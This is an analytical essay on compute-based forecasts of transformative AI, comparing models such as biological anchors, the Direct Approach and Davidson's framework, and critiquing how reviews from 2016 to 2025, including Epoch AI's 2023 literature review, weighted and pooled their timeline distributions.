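# Combining compute-based AI timeline models into one forecast

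## What the timeline models forecast and why people combine them

AI timeline models forecast quantitatively when artificial intelligence will reach some very high level of ability or effect on the world. The milestone is usually transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI whose effect on society is comparable to that of the agricultural or industrial revolution. Most of the influential models are based on computation, measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer. The modeller estimates how much computation it would take to train such a system, projects how much developers will be able to afford each year, and derives a date from the two. The resulting dates differ by decades, so researchers have compared the models, weighted them and averaged their forecasts.

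### How to read a timeline distribution

A model of this kind usually gives a timeline distribution rather than a single year. This is a curve that shows, for each year, the probability that the milestone has arrived by then. *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future of AI*, a 2023 essay from Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, ends with the author's own curve, which gives 18% by 2030, 34% by 2035, 50% by 2045 and 78% by 2100. The median is the year when the curve reaches 50%, here 2045. The single most likely year is earlier, 2029, because the probability per year peaks early and then declines over many decades. A good reason to quote medians rather than averages is that a forecast that puts any probability on "never" has no finite average.

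For many decisions, the two ends of the curve, called its tails, matter more than the middle. Forecasts with similar medians can have quite different tails. In a 2023 review of ten forecasts, Epoch AI put the median of the forecasting platform Metaculus at 2039 and that of the researcher Ajeya Cotra's personal forecast at 2040. But Metaculus gave a 29% probability by 2030 and Cotra gave 15%, while by 2100 Cotra gave 97% and Metaculus 83%.

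### Computation required and computation available

The compute models share a skeleton. One part is a probability distribution over the computation that training TAI would require, given the algorithms of some fixed year. The other is a projection of effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms that get the same result from fewer operations. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, writes the effective compute of the largest training run as a product:

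effective compute = software quality × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The growth rates of the three factors therefore add up. Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance, enters as growth in software quality. In Davidson's illustration, one FLOP with 2025 software may be worth ten with 2020 software. If R is the requirement and E(t) the effective compute that a developer can afford in year t, then

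P(TAI by year t) = P(R ≤ E(t))

Epoch AI's essay centred R at about 10³² FLOP, with a standard deviation of about three orders of magnitude (factors of ten). If R follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale and effective compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, the average pace in Davidson's simplest calculation, the probability of TAI is roughly 16% when the largest affordable run reaches 10²⁹ FLOP. It rises to 50% six years later, when the run reaches 10³² FLOP, and to 84% after another six years. At this pace, each extra factor of ten in the requirement delays TAI by two years. The delay is longer once growth slows, for instance because spending is limited by the size of the economy.

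These models forecast the date at which the training run becomes affordable, and modellers use it as a stand-in for the date at which TAI arrives. According to Epoch AI's *Grokking “Forecasting TAI with biological anchors”* (2022), Cotra, who built the first of these models, thought this substitution gives too much probability to the early years, when regulation or an unforeseen bottleneck could delay TAI, and too little to the later ones, by which time researchers will probably have found routes other than scaling up the algorithms of 2020.

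### The main kinds of model

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a draft report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), estimates the compute requirement from six biological hypotheses, or anchors. The lowest, the lifetime anchor, starts from the computation a human brain performs between birth and the age of 32, and has a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP. The highest, the evolution anchor, starts from all the computation in animals' nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10⁴¹ FLOP. The genome anchor takes its parameter count from the size of the human genome. The other three scale up existing kinds of neural network to roughly the brain's processing power, and differ in how much experience the system needs before anyone can tell whether a change to it has helped (a short, medium or long "horizon"). The forecast is already a weighted average of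 these hypotheses. Cotra gave 5% to the lifetime anchor, 20%, 30% and 15% to the short, medium and long horizons, and 10% each to the genome and evolution anchors. The last 10% covers the possibility that all six estimates are too low. Combined with projections of spending, hardware prices and algorithms, these weights give a probability of TAI of 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, with a median of 2052. Part of the late tail is simply assumed, because Cotra counts the last 10% as no TAI this century.

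The Direct Approach, which Epoch AI released in 2023, replaces the biology with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's prediction error falls as its training computation grows. It assumes that if nobody can tell a model's mathematics papers from those of human mathematicians, the model is at least as competent as they are. The part of the error that further training could remove measures how far the model's text still departs from human text. The smaller that part is, the more text a judge needs to tell the two apart. The scaling laws can therefore be used to estimate, for any amount of training computation, the length of text over which the model passes for human. The user chooses the required length, such as that of a scientific paper, and a "slowdown" factor for how far human judges fall short of an ideal one. The result is an upper bound on the training computation needed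 for TAI, because there may be ways to reach TAI that take less computation than imitating people. Epoch AI's essay put the requirement below about 10³⁵ FLOP with 2022 algorithms, for texts longer than the average scientific manuscript. An interactive model then adds growth rates for spending, hardware and algorithms and returns a timeline distribution, typically with TAI five to 45 years away.

Davidson's compute-centric model keeps Cotra's distribution over training requirements but changes the supply side. AI that can already do some of the economy's cognitive tasks speeds up chip design, algorithms research and economic growth, which makes the computation for the next step available sooner. The model's inputs include the training requirement, the returns to research spending and the "effective FLOP gap", which is how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that can perform all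 cognitive tasks than AI that can perform 20% of them. Davidson's best guess for this gap is a factor of 10,000, though anything from ten to a hundred million seemed plausible. The model projects software, hardware, training budgets and GDP over time. Davidson built it mainly to estimate the time from 20% to 100% automation, for which the median is about three years. It also forecasts full automation in 2043, compared with 2053 for biological anchors. Some of that ten-year difference comes from a higher ceiling on spending and from using very large amounts of computation to run the finished systems. The feedback from partial automation also has a large effect. When Epoch AI switched it off in the default scenario, full automation moved from about 2040 to 2053.

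In economic models, investment responds to what AI earns. In *GATE* (2025), which Epoch AI built, investment buys effective compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and output pays for more investment. A hypothetical planner chooses the investment path that maximises the discounted value of consumption. The user sets T, the effective compute at which AI can do every task, and Δ, the number of orders of magnitude below T at which further automation begins. The automated share stays at its starting level until compute reaches T/10^Δ, then rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, reaching 100% at T. If Δ is 4, each tenfold increase in compute over this range automates a quarter of the tasks that were left to people at the start. For each setting, the model returns one scenario, with paths for investment, the share of tasks automated and world output. To get a timeline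 distribution, users have to put probabilities on the settings. Epoch AI does not offer the results as forecasts. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that the model by default immediately assigns 20% of world output to AI development, and its *AI and explosive growth redux* calls the model's default growth of 23% in 2027 extremely unlikely.

All four are inside-view models, built from the causes of AI progress. Outside-view models start from base rates, such as how often researchers reach comparable goals, and they give much later dates. The best known is Davidson's earlier semi-informative priors model. It combines a guess at how hard the problem looked when AI research began with the record of unsuccessful effort since. Epoch AI puts its probabilities at 11% by 2050 and 20% by 2100. Another model uses the pace of major discoveries since 1945 and a guess at the share still missing,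 and gives 15% by 2100. A third uses the number of times the world economy doubled between earlier shifts to a new mode of production, and gives 21%. None of the three has a median before 2100.

### Reasons to combine the models, and to refuse

The simplest reason to combine timeline models is that no single one has proved reliable enough to use alone. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy called biological anchors the most informative forecast of transformative AI in Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, but a follow-up post is titled *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. The forecast's later record supports that caution, since it shows that a model can get the mechanism right and still miss the date by a decade or more. According to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Cotra was right about scaling, and mostly right where contemporaries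 challenged her assumptions, but a date in the 2050s no longer looks plausible.

Combining models may also cancel errors. If one modeller sets the requirement too high and another sets the growth of computing too high, the average of their dates can be closer to the truth than either date. Errors cancel this way only when they have different sources. Any mistake in Cotra's distribution over requirements also affects Davidson's 2043 forecast, so averaging the two models will not remove it. Nobody can check the size or direction of the errors until the milestone arrives.

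Epoch AI noted in 2022 that Cotra's results were already informing work on AI governance, at least anecdotally. Biological anchors gives a 53% chance that TAI comes after 2050, while semi-informative priors gives 89%. A funder considering a programme that pays off only if TAI comes after 2050 has to make one decision from these two estimates.

The first argument against combining the models is that they forecast different milestones. Even those presented as forecasts of TAI define it differently. Other forecasts are about different events. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) forecasts when coding will be fully automated, among other things, and surveys of machine-learning researchers use two milestones of their own.

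| Source | Event |
|---|---|
| Biological anchors | A developer can afford to train one model whose copies would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did |
| Epoch AI's compute-based essay | World output or energy use exceeds 130% of its previous yearly peak, or fewer than a billion people remain alive |
| Davidson's model | AI could readily perform virtually all cognitive tasks |
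| *GATE* | AI can do essentially every task in the economy |
| AI Futures Project | Automated Coder (AC): a leading AI company would sooner lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would prefer AI researchers alone to a team of the best human researchers without AI |
| Researcher surveys | Machines are better and cheaper than people at every task (HLMI), or at every occupation (FAOL) |

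These events could fall many years apart. Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* distinguishes AI's capabilities from its effects on the world, and notes that regulation could keep very capable systems out of the economy for decades. Some of the spread in dates therefore comes from forecasting different events rather than from disagreement. Someone who expects AI to take over coding well before every other occupation will give an early date for AC and a late one for FAOL, and the average of the two dates is not a forecast of either event. Epoch AI gave a similar warning about its own averages.

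One model may also simply be better, in which case averaging makes the forecast worse. Davidson's model could be better than biological anchors, because it has the same requirements and adds a feedback that anybody who expects useful AI before TAI will probably accept. On that view, biological anchors is the same model without the feedback, and giving it half the weight amounts to assuming a 50% chance that the feedback does not exist. I do not think this argument is conclusive, because adding mechanisms to a model does not guarantee a more accurate date. *GATE* includes the most economics, yet its default run has the world economy growing by 23% in 2027, which seems implausible.

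### Listing, averaging and exchanging inputs

People use "combining" to mean three operations. Listing puts forecasts side by side and leaves the judgement to the reader. Averaging merges the forecast probabilities for each year. A linear pool takes their weighted arithmetic average, and a logarithmic pool, as used here, takes the weighted geometric mean of the odds. Exchanging inputs means running one source's estimate of an input, such as the growth of spending on training runs, through another source's model. Davidson did this with Cotra's distribution over requirements, and Epoch AI's interactive model lets users substitute the same distribution for its own.

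The operations can give very different answers from the same two sources. One source here is a model-based forecast, the output of an explicit model with stated inputs. The other is a judgement-based forecast, which a person or group states after weighing everything they know. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), superforecasters, people with an unusually good record on shorter-range questions, forecast some of the quantities that the Direct Approach takes in. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* sets out the results for TAI by 2070:

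| Operation | Probability of TAI by 2070 |
|---|---|
| Listing | 76% from the Direct Approach with Epoch AI's inputs; 3.75% from the superforecasters when asked directly |
| Averaging (linear pool, equal weights) | About 40% |
| Exchanging inputs (superforecasters' inputs in the Direct Approach) | 53% |

The 40% is calculated directly from the two listed figures. Neither source forecasts the 53%, since the superforecasters' own answer is about a fourteenth of it and Epoch AI chose other inputs. The 53% does help locate the disagreement. Swapping the inputs closes 23 of the 72 percentage points between the two sources, so most of the gap must come from inputs the superforecasters did not supply, the model's structure, or inconsistency in the superforecasters' own answers.

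## Reviews of the evidence from 2016 to 2025

The earliest reviewers of timeline evidence mostly listed surveys, trends and, later, models side by side, and then stated their own probability. One exercise in 2022 used a calculation for that last step instead.

### Open Philanthropy before biological anchors

Open Philanthropy first reviewed the evidence while investigating the risks of advanced AI as a possible area for grants. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015, updated 2016) compared expert surveys with extrapolations of hardware trends. Its milestone was a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, a lower bar than the HLMI of later surveys. Muehlhauser thought only one survey was free of obvious selection problems. It polled the 100 most cited living AI scientists, and the median answer was a 50% chance of reaching the milestone by 2050.

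The hardware extrapolations were forerunners of the compute models. Forecasters estimated how much computation a human brain performs and asked when a computer that fast would be affordable. Their answers ranged from "already" to 2087. Muehlhauser gave these forecasts very little weight because estimates of the brain's computation differed by many orders of magnitude and most of the AI scientists he had spoken to expected software to be the bottleneck. Forecasters who allowed for the software problem did so by adding a guess.

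Hardware and expert opinion nevertheless pointed to similar dates. Muehlhauser warned that the two were not fully independent, because well-known extrapolations by the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil may have influenced the experts. His own 70% interval ran from 10 to 120 years. He also noticed that when he seemed to change someone's mind about part of their reasoning, such as how much past failed forecasts should count, their overall estimate rarely moved. Improving a model's inputs may therefore do little to settle disagreements about timelines.

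In a companion study, Muehlhauser asked whether past hype was a reason to discount new forecasts. He read histories of the field and traced famous predictions to their sources. He found one clear period of over-optimism about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973, and even that period's reputation is partly due to bad reporting. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought adult-level machine intelligence was more than 50 years away. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect. This history is weak support for a rule that AI forecasts always predict dates that are too early, though the record is limited. About 70% of the individual forecasts that researchers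 had collected came from the field's founders, one close-knit group of futurists, or people whom a single interviewer had approached in 2011 and 2012.

Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, estimated a probability of at least 10% that TAI would arrive within 20 years, by 2036. He gave surveys and trends little weight, since he suspected that survey respondents were answering off the cuff. He relied mostly on long discussions with three early-career researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, who were helping to list the core unsolved problems in AI. The list did not look especially long, and no problem on it clearly required decades of trial and error. The combined views of the people compiling it implied a probability of 10% or more. Karnofsky acknowledged that the three were friends of his and not a representative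 sample, and that outsiders could not check the reasoning. He gave no median date.

### Karnofsky's table of 2021

By 2021 Open Philanthropy had published long technical reports that outsiders could check. Karnofsky, in *AI Timelines*, summarised them in one table alongside a survey of AI researchers. Three of its rows gave probabilities by date, and his own conclusion can be set beneath them:

| | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
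|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of AI researchers | about 20% | about 50% | about 70% |
| Biological anchors | over 10% | about 50% by 2055 | about 80% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 13% | 20% |
| Karnofsky's conclusion | over 10% | about 50% | about two thirds |

Karnofsky did not say how he got from the upper rows to the last one, but his figures allow a rough estimate of the weights. Suppose he used a linear pool that gives semi-informative priors weight *w* and splits the rest equally between the survey and biological anchors. His two thirds by 2100 then implies that *w* is about 15%, because 0.85 × 75% + 0.15 × 20% ≈ 67%. His 50% by 2060 implies a weight of only a few per cent. The figures are too rounded for the difference to mean much, but a low weight fits his use of the model under "burden of proof", as a measure of how strong the other evidence had to be.

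Karnofsky's figure for 2036 was the same as five years earlier, although the evidence behind it had changed from private conversations to published reports. His table can't show whether the conversations had been a good guide or whether Karnofsky, who was co-chief executive of the organisation that produced most of the reports, was readier to accept work that agreed with him.

### The burden of proof

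Many people initially find such forecasts too wild to believe without very strong evidence. In an August 2021 post on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky tried to make this reaction precise. Listeners doubt a founder who promises to build the next Google because hardly any start-up becomes Google. This kind of comparison gives a prior probability that the founder's evidence has to overcome. Karnofsky then asked which comparisons apply to TAI and how low a prior each one gives.

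The harshest objection comes from counting centuries. Karnofsky put the chance that this is the most important century for humanity at 15–30%. If humanity's future is about as long as its past, there are between 1,000 and 100,000 centuries, so the prior for any one of them is at most one in 1,000. Karnofsky answered that this century is unusual in several ways. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and the first programmable computers are less than a century old. He conceded that his best version of the prior, also about one in 1,000, was roughly 100 times lower than his own estimate. Getting from one in 1,000 to 15–30% takes evidence about 180 to 430 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

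But that burden applies to the claim that this is the most important century. TAI could arrive this century without making it the most important one, and the prior for TAI alone is much higher. Semi-informative priors gives 20% by 2100, or odds of one to four. Karnofsky's probability of two thirds is odds of two to one, so the evidence has to multiply the odds by eight. For 2060 the factor is about seven. A survey and a rough model could plausibly provide that much evidence together if they don't rely on the same assumptions. But the factor depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 5% by 2100, the low end of the range that Cold Takes reports for the semi-informative priors model, it rises to 38.

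Karnofsky conceded most to the objection about economic growth. World output has grown by a few per cent a year for two centuries, and TAI would imply much faster growth. He thought this was a good reason to doubt arrival dates before 2036 in particular. Over several thousand years, though, growth has mostly accelerated, and one projection of that acceleration reaches explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. The model behind it does not fit the Industrial Revolution well, so Karnofsky used the projection only to argue that rapid change is less strange than it looks.

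None of this amounts to an expert consensus, and Karnofsky did not claim one. He argued that nobody has the job of forecasting TAI, so waiting for a mature field to agree could take decades, and there may not be that much time. He also argued that publishing the claim and acting on it would bring out any strong rebuttal sooner, and that people who ignore every hypothesis without a consensus behind it would be certain to miss the important ones early on.

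The argument is most useful for decisions that do not depend on the exact date, because it gives no reason to prefer a median of 2060 to one of 2080. A funder deciding whether to prepare for TAI needs to know whether its probability over the next few decades is 1% or 10%, and even the row of the table with the lowest probability gives 8% by 2036. To reach 1%, the funder would have to reject both the survey and biological anchors, and use the bottom of the range for semi-informative priors.

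### Replacing judgement with a formula

Simon and Vasco, in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, looked for flaws in the 2021 synthesis as part of a 2022 competition. They complained that Karnofsky had stated no weights and had defined TAI too loosely for anyone to check the forecast later. They also pointed out that six of the nine works in the table came from Open Philanthropy. To see whether the conclusion followed from the evidence, they took the three forecasts that gave dates and fitted a curve to each one's probabilities for 2036 and 2100. They then averaged the curves, weighting each by the inverse of its variance σ²:

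weight of forecast *i* = (1/σᵢ²) / (sum of 1/σ² over all three)

This gave 65% of the weight to biological anchors, 30% to the survey and 5% to semi-informative priors. The average probability was 19% by 2036, 39% by 2060 and 74% by 2100. Simon and Vasco concluded that Karnofsky's probabilities were reasonable.

The combined forecast gives 39% by 2060, compared with Karnofsky's 50%, mainly because of the fitted curves. The curve for biological anchors gives 40% by 2060, although Cotra's own median was in the early 2050s, and the curve for the survey is also too low. Simon and Vasco noted that their curves were less accurate around that year. The same weights give roughly 50% when applied to the sources' own figures for 2060.

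The weights are harder to defend. Inverse-variance weighting suits repeated measurements of one quantity, where a small variance means a precise instrument, but the variance of a timeline distribution measures how widely the forecaster spread the dates. Semi-informative priors got 5% because it spreads its probability over centuries, which is not evidence that it is a worse model. Under this rule, a forecaster could gain weight just by being overconfident. Equal weights on the same curves would give 17%, 31% and 56%. The 2036 figure would barely change, but the 2100 figure would fall by 18 points.

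Another objection concerned Cotra's conservative and aggressive variants of biological anchors, which had medians of 2090 and 2040. A commenter argued that these were not the ends of a formal confidence interval, so nobody should average them to get a new central estimate. Vasco agreed, and replied that the fitted curve used only Cotra's best guesses, 18% by 2036 and 80% by 2100. This answers the objection, but it also means the curve leaves out Cotra's uncertainty about the model itself. She thought anything from 2% to 45% by 2036 might be defensible. Biological anchors received 65% of the weight because it scored well on a measure of precision that ignores this range.

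### The reviews of 2024 and 2025

Epoch AI's January 2023 review used explicit weights, but the next two reviewers went back to listing forecasts without weighting them. *Timelines to Transformative AI* (Qureshi, 2024), written for the research group Convergence Analysis, collected expert and public surveys, forecasts from forecasting platforms and superforecasters, statements by more than a dozen prominent individuals, and two compute models (biological anchors and the Direct Approach), but did not pool them into one distribution. Most of the recent medians were 10 to 40 years away, between 2034 and 2064, and Qureshi concluded that timelines of around 15 years or less were plausible enough to prepare for.

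The count of medians depends on which forecasters are included. Qureshi began with well-known figures, saw that the sample leaned towards early dates, and so added sceptics such as the economist Robin Hanson. The window may also reflect a default guess, since Muehlhauser had suggested in 2015 that people with no idea when a technology will arrive tend to place it 10 to 50 years away. He had also suggested that the median AI forecast had been receding by about a year every year. Qureshi discussed the same worry, along with the possibility that forecasters were copying one another, but still thought their agreement provided some evidence.

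The careers charity 80,000 Hours published its review in March 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, by Benjamin Todd, compares five groups by the year in which each reached a 25% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that matches people across most intellectual work:

| Group and date of forecast | 25% chance by |
|---|---|
| Leaders of AI companies, January 2025 | 2026 |
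| Metaculus forecasters, January 2025 | 2027 |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters, 2023 | about 2029 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | about 2032 |
| Superforecasters in the XPT, 2022 | 2047 |

Todd listed the weaknesses of each group, gave all of them "some weight", and concluded that AGI before 2030 was a realistic possibility, although many experts expected it much later. The simple average of the five dates is 2032, and the median is 2029. Most of that gap comes from the superforecasters, whose answers predate ChatGPT.

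Events have since tested the groups' shorter-range forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress the most. AI researchers did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. In a December 2024 survey, their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem of the Millennium Prize class was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one in September 2026. Company leaders, whom the 2025 review had rated lower because of their incentive to hype, were only slightly too optimistic. Accuracy in forecasting benchmarks and revenue over 18 months is an imperfect guide to who is right about AGI, but it is a reason to give the superforecasters' date of 2047 less weight than the other dates.

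### How the evidence and the dates changed

| Review | Main evidence | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muehlhauser, 2015–16 | Surveys, hardware trends | Prose | 70% interval of 10–120 years |
| Karnofsky, 2016 | Talks with AI researchers | Judgement | At least 10% by 2036 |
| Karnofsky, 2021 | Biological anchors, survey, base rates | Table, then judgement | Median about 2060 |
| Simon and Vasco, 2022 | Three forecasts from that table | Weighted average | 39% by 2060, 74% by 2100 |
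| Qureshi, 2024 | Surveys, platforms, individuals, two compute models | Table and prose | Most medians 2034–2064 |
| 80,000 Hours, 2025 | Five groups of experts | Table, informal weighing | AGI before 2030 realistic |

Only Karnofsky in 2021 gave a central date, so the best comparison uses the 25% point. A straight line between his probabilities for 2036 and 2060 reaches 25% by about 2045 at the latest. The corresponding middle date in the 2025 review is 2029, up to 16 years earlier. Part of this shift may come from changes in the milestone and sources, but individual groups' forecasts also moved much earlier. 80,000 Hours notes that, over four years, the Metaculus estimate for AGI fell from 50 years away to five.

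Over the same period, compute models became less central to these reviews. Biological anchors had 65% of the weight in the 2022 calculation, but by 2024 it was one entry in a long table. In 2025 no compute model appeared among the five groups, because Todd left the argument from compute and algorithms for a separate article. Todd preferred that argument to the expert forecasts.

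## Epoch's 2023 review: ten forecasts and eight sets of weights

Epoch AI's *Literature review of transformative artificial intelligence timelines* (Wynroe, Atkinson and Sevilla, 2023) collected ten forecasts and fitted a curve to each. It then averaged the curves, weighting them by how much eight staff members said they trusted each source. Simon and Vasco's formula had instead given more weight to narrower forecasts.

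The review divides the ten forecasts into five model-based and five judgement-based ones, and never merges the two groups. Epoch AI saw the model-based forecasts as input for a prior and the judgement-based ones as closer to a final opinion. Because the judgement-based forecasts already reflect the models, averaging the two groups together would count some of the models twice.

| Model-based forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
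|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Semi-informative priors | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based model | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Brain emulation | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| **Pooled** | 8% | 27% | 54% | 2089 | |

| Judgement-based forecast | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
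|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Samotsvety | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| Survey of AI researchers, 2022 | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
| **Pooled** | 25% | 57% | 88% | 2045 | |

Epoch AI combined the models in a linear pool because it regarded them as rival sets of assumptions. It used a logarithmic pool for the judgements, which it regarded as informed opinions on one question. The medians of the two pools are 44 years apart.

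The review included only forecasts that had a reasonably detailed explanation and were easy to express as probabilities. This ruled out the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, and David Roodman's model of long-run economic growth, which has no explicit date for TAI.

### The three lesser-known models

The phase-transition model estimates when the world economy will next shift to a much faster mode of growth. It comes from Metaculus' *Phase Transitions and AGI*, an entry by Ege Erdil in a forecasting essay contest. There have been two such shifts, from foraging to farming and from farming to industry. By Robin Hanson's estimates, world output doubled about 8.9 times during the foraging phase and 7.5 times during the farming phase. The industrial phase has already lasted about ten doublings. Erdil's preferred version assumes that a phase has the same unknown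 chance of ending at every point, measured in doublings, and updates a deliberately uninformative prior on these three numbers. The probability that the industrial phase ends within the next *x* doublings then works out at

1 − (26.4 / (26.4 + *x*))²

Here 26.4 is the total number of doublings so far, and the exponent is the number of completed phases. For two more doublings, or about 40 years at the current pace, the result is 14%. If the next transition came within roughly a century, Erdil thought AI was about 65% likely to cause it.

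Erdil meant this figure as a prior. He broadly accepted that the world looks as it would if TAI were two to five doublings away, which is roughly what biological anchors implies. But he argued that a median of two doublings requires evidence about six times as likely if the transition is that close as if it is further off, and he did not think AI progress had provided such evidence. On this view, a forecaster should start with the base rate and update it on the evidence from compute. Epoch AI instead took a weighted average of the base rate and the compute model.

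The Median Group, a research group, built the insights-based model. According to the group's description, quoted in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, AI advances by accumulating fundamental insights, and computing power alone will not be enough. The modellers listed discoveries since 1945 that they considered at least as significant as the LSTM, a neural-network design from the 1990s, and fitted a straight line to their number over time. Combining this line with a guess at the fraction of necessary insights already found gives a date. Epoch AI pointed out that the line could be wrong in either direction, because the easy discoveries may have come first or growing investment may speed up the later ones.

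Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, forecasts when it will be possible to scan a human brain and run it as software. He simulates 100,000 futures, drawing at random for each the computation required, a budget between a million and a billion dollars, the future price of computing, and the time that scanning and neuroscience will take. Emulation arrives once the scanning and neuroscience are ready and the budget buys enough computation. In the futures where this happens, the median date is 2064. In 20% of all the simulated futures, computers never become powerful enough. That share rises to 51% with the price data from an earlier version of the paper. Hanson complained on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that the earlier version made computing costs stop falling for good by about 2040.

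Epoch AI appears to have used Sandberg's figures without the futures in which emulation never arrives. Its table gives 88% by 2100, although only 80% of the simulations ever produce emulation. Averaging this model with the others is a more basic problem. Daniel Eth, commenting on the forum post that announced the review (Sevilla 2023, *Literature review of TAI timelines*), objected that emulation is a separate path to TAI. If machine learning has a 47% chance of producing TAI by 2050 and emulation independently has a 25% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 60%, but any average of the two lies between 25% and 47%. Sevilla replied that many of the other models, such as the outside-view ones, already implicitly allow for emulation. That is a reason not to add emulation's probability to theirs, but it does not make averaging correct. Because the emulation model has a weight of 0.03,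 neither problem changes the pooled result by much.

### Fitting the curves

Most of the sources give probabilities for only a few dates. Epoch AI filled in the rest by fitting a gamma distribution to each source. This curve can rise early and still have a long tail, but it has only two adjustable parameters, so it often misses some of the source's own figures. The effect is visible in the first table, where the pooled probability by 2030 is 8% even though one model gives 8% and the other four give less. Averaging the table's entries directly gives about 6% by 2030, 29% by 2050 and 51% by 2100, compared with the published 8%, 27% and 54%.

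These small differences in probability can move the median by years, because the pooled curve rises by only about a third of a percentage point per year between 2089 and 2100. Losing three points would delay the median by about eight years, to the late 2090s. The 2089 median is therefore much less precise than it looks, and the probabilities for fixed years are safer to quote.

The fitting distorted Karnofsky's forecast most. The first version of the review treated his figure of over 10% by 2036 as exactly 10%. A reader of Epoch AI's post on the forum LessWrong objected that this would make the curve too low, and Epoch AI dropped the 2036 figure. The new curve, which uses only his figures for 2060 and 2100, gives 24% by 2030. That is compatible with what Karnofsky wrote, but he is unlikely to have meant it. If his 2030 figure were 10%, the pooled judgement for that year would fall by about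 two percentage points.

The method works better with more data to fit. Samotsvety's forecast combines the forecasts of eight team members. Atkinson fitted a curve to each member's forecast and combined the curves, which gave 28% by 2030, 59% by 2050 and 89% by 2100. These results were close to the team's own aggregate, slightly higher for 2030 and 2100 and slightly lower for 2050.

### What the staff were asked, and how far they disagreed

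Epoch AI asked its staff how likely each model's assumptions and methodology were to be essentially accurate. For each judgement-based forecast, it asked how likely the forecaster was to be well calibrated on this problem, meaning that events given a 60% probability, for example, happen about 60% of the time. It then scaled each person's answers to add up to one within each group, models and judgement-based forecasts, and averaged them across the eight people. Epoch AI described the results as a rough guide to relative trust that did not necessarily reflect the staff's own timelines.

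The scaling discards the probability that all five models are wrong, so the pooled forecast gives that possibility no weight. Someone who gives each model a 4% chance of being essentially right, which leaves an 80% chance that none is, ends up with the same weights as someone who gives each model a 20% chance.

The next table gives each respondent's weights for the models. The last two columns show the results of applying each set of weights separately to the probabilities in the first table.

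| Respondent | Biological anchors | Semi-informative priors | Other three | TAI by 2050 | TAI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 41% | 69% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 38% | 65% |
| 6 | 0.68 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 35% | 62% |
| 7 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.31 | 28% | 49% |
| 8 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 28% | 49% |
| 2 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 26% | 46% |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 25% | 44% |
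| 5 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 16% | 33% |

All eight respondents worked at the same small institute and weighted the same five models, yet their weights imply probabilities of TAI by 2050 ranging from 16% to 41%. Five of the eight sets of weights make TAI this century less likely than not, in some cases only slightly. Epoch AI described its team as split between people who weighted inside-view and outside-view models equally and people who preferred inside-view ones. This is roughly true of seven respondents, but Respondent 5 gave 79% of the weight to outside-view models. The published average weight of 0.50 for biological anchors therefore combines quite different views. It is also slightly too low, since the eight printed weights average 0.52. The published average for phase transitions is 0.16, but the printed weights average 0.14. Correcting both would raise the pooled probabilities by about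 one percentage point.

The staff disagreed about the human forecasters too. They gave Samotsvety weights from 0.24 to 0.55, and Cotra's personal forecast weights from 0.05 to 0.47. Respondents who trusted biological anchors tended to trust Cotra's own forecast as well. But these disagreements had little effect, because the five judgement-based forecasts for 2050 are fairly close together. Pooling them separately with each respondent's weights gives a probability between 54% and 59% by that year. Epoch AI also noted that its pooled model forecast was sensitive to the weights, and even more so to the averaging method, while the pooled judgements were less affected by either.

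### Why the judgements came out earlier

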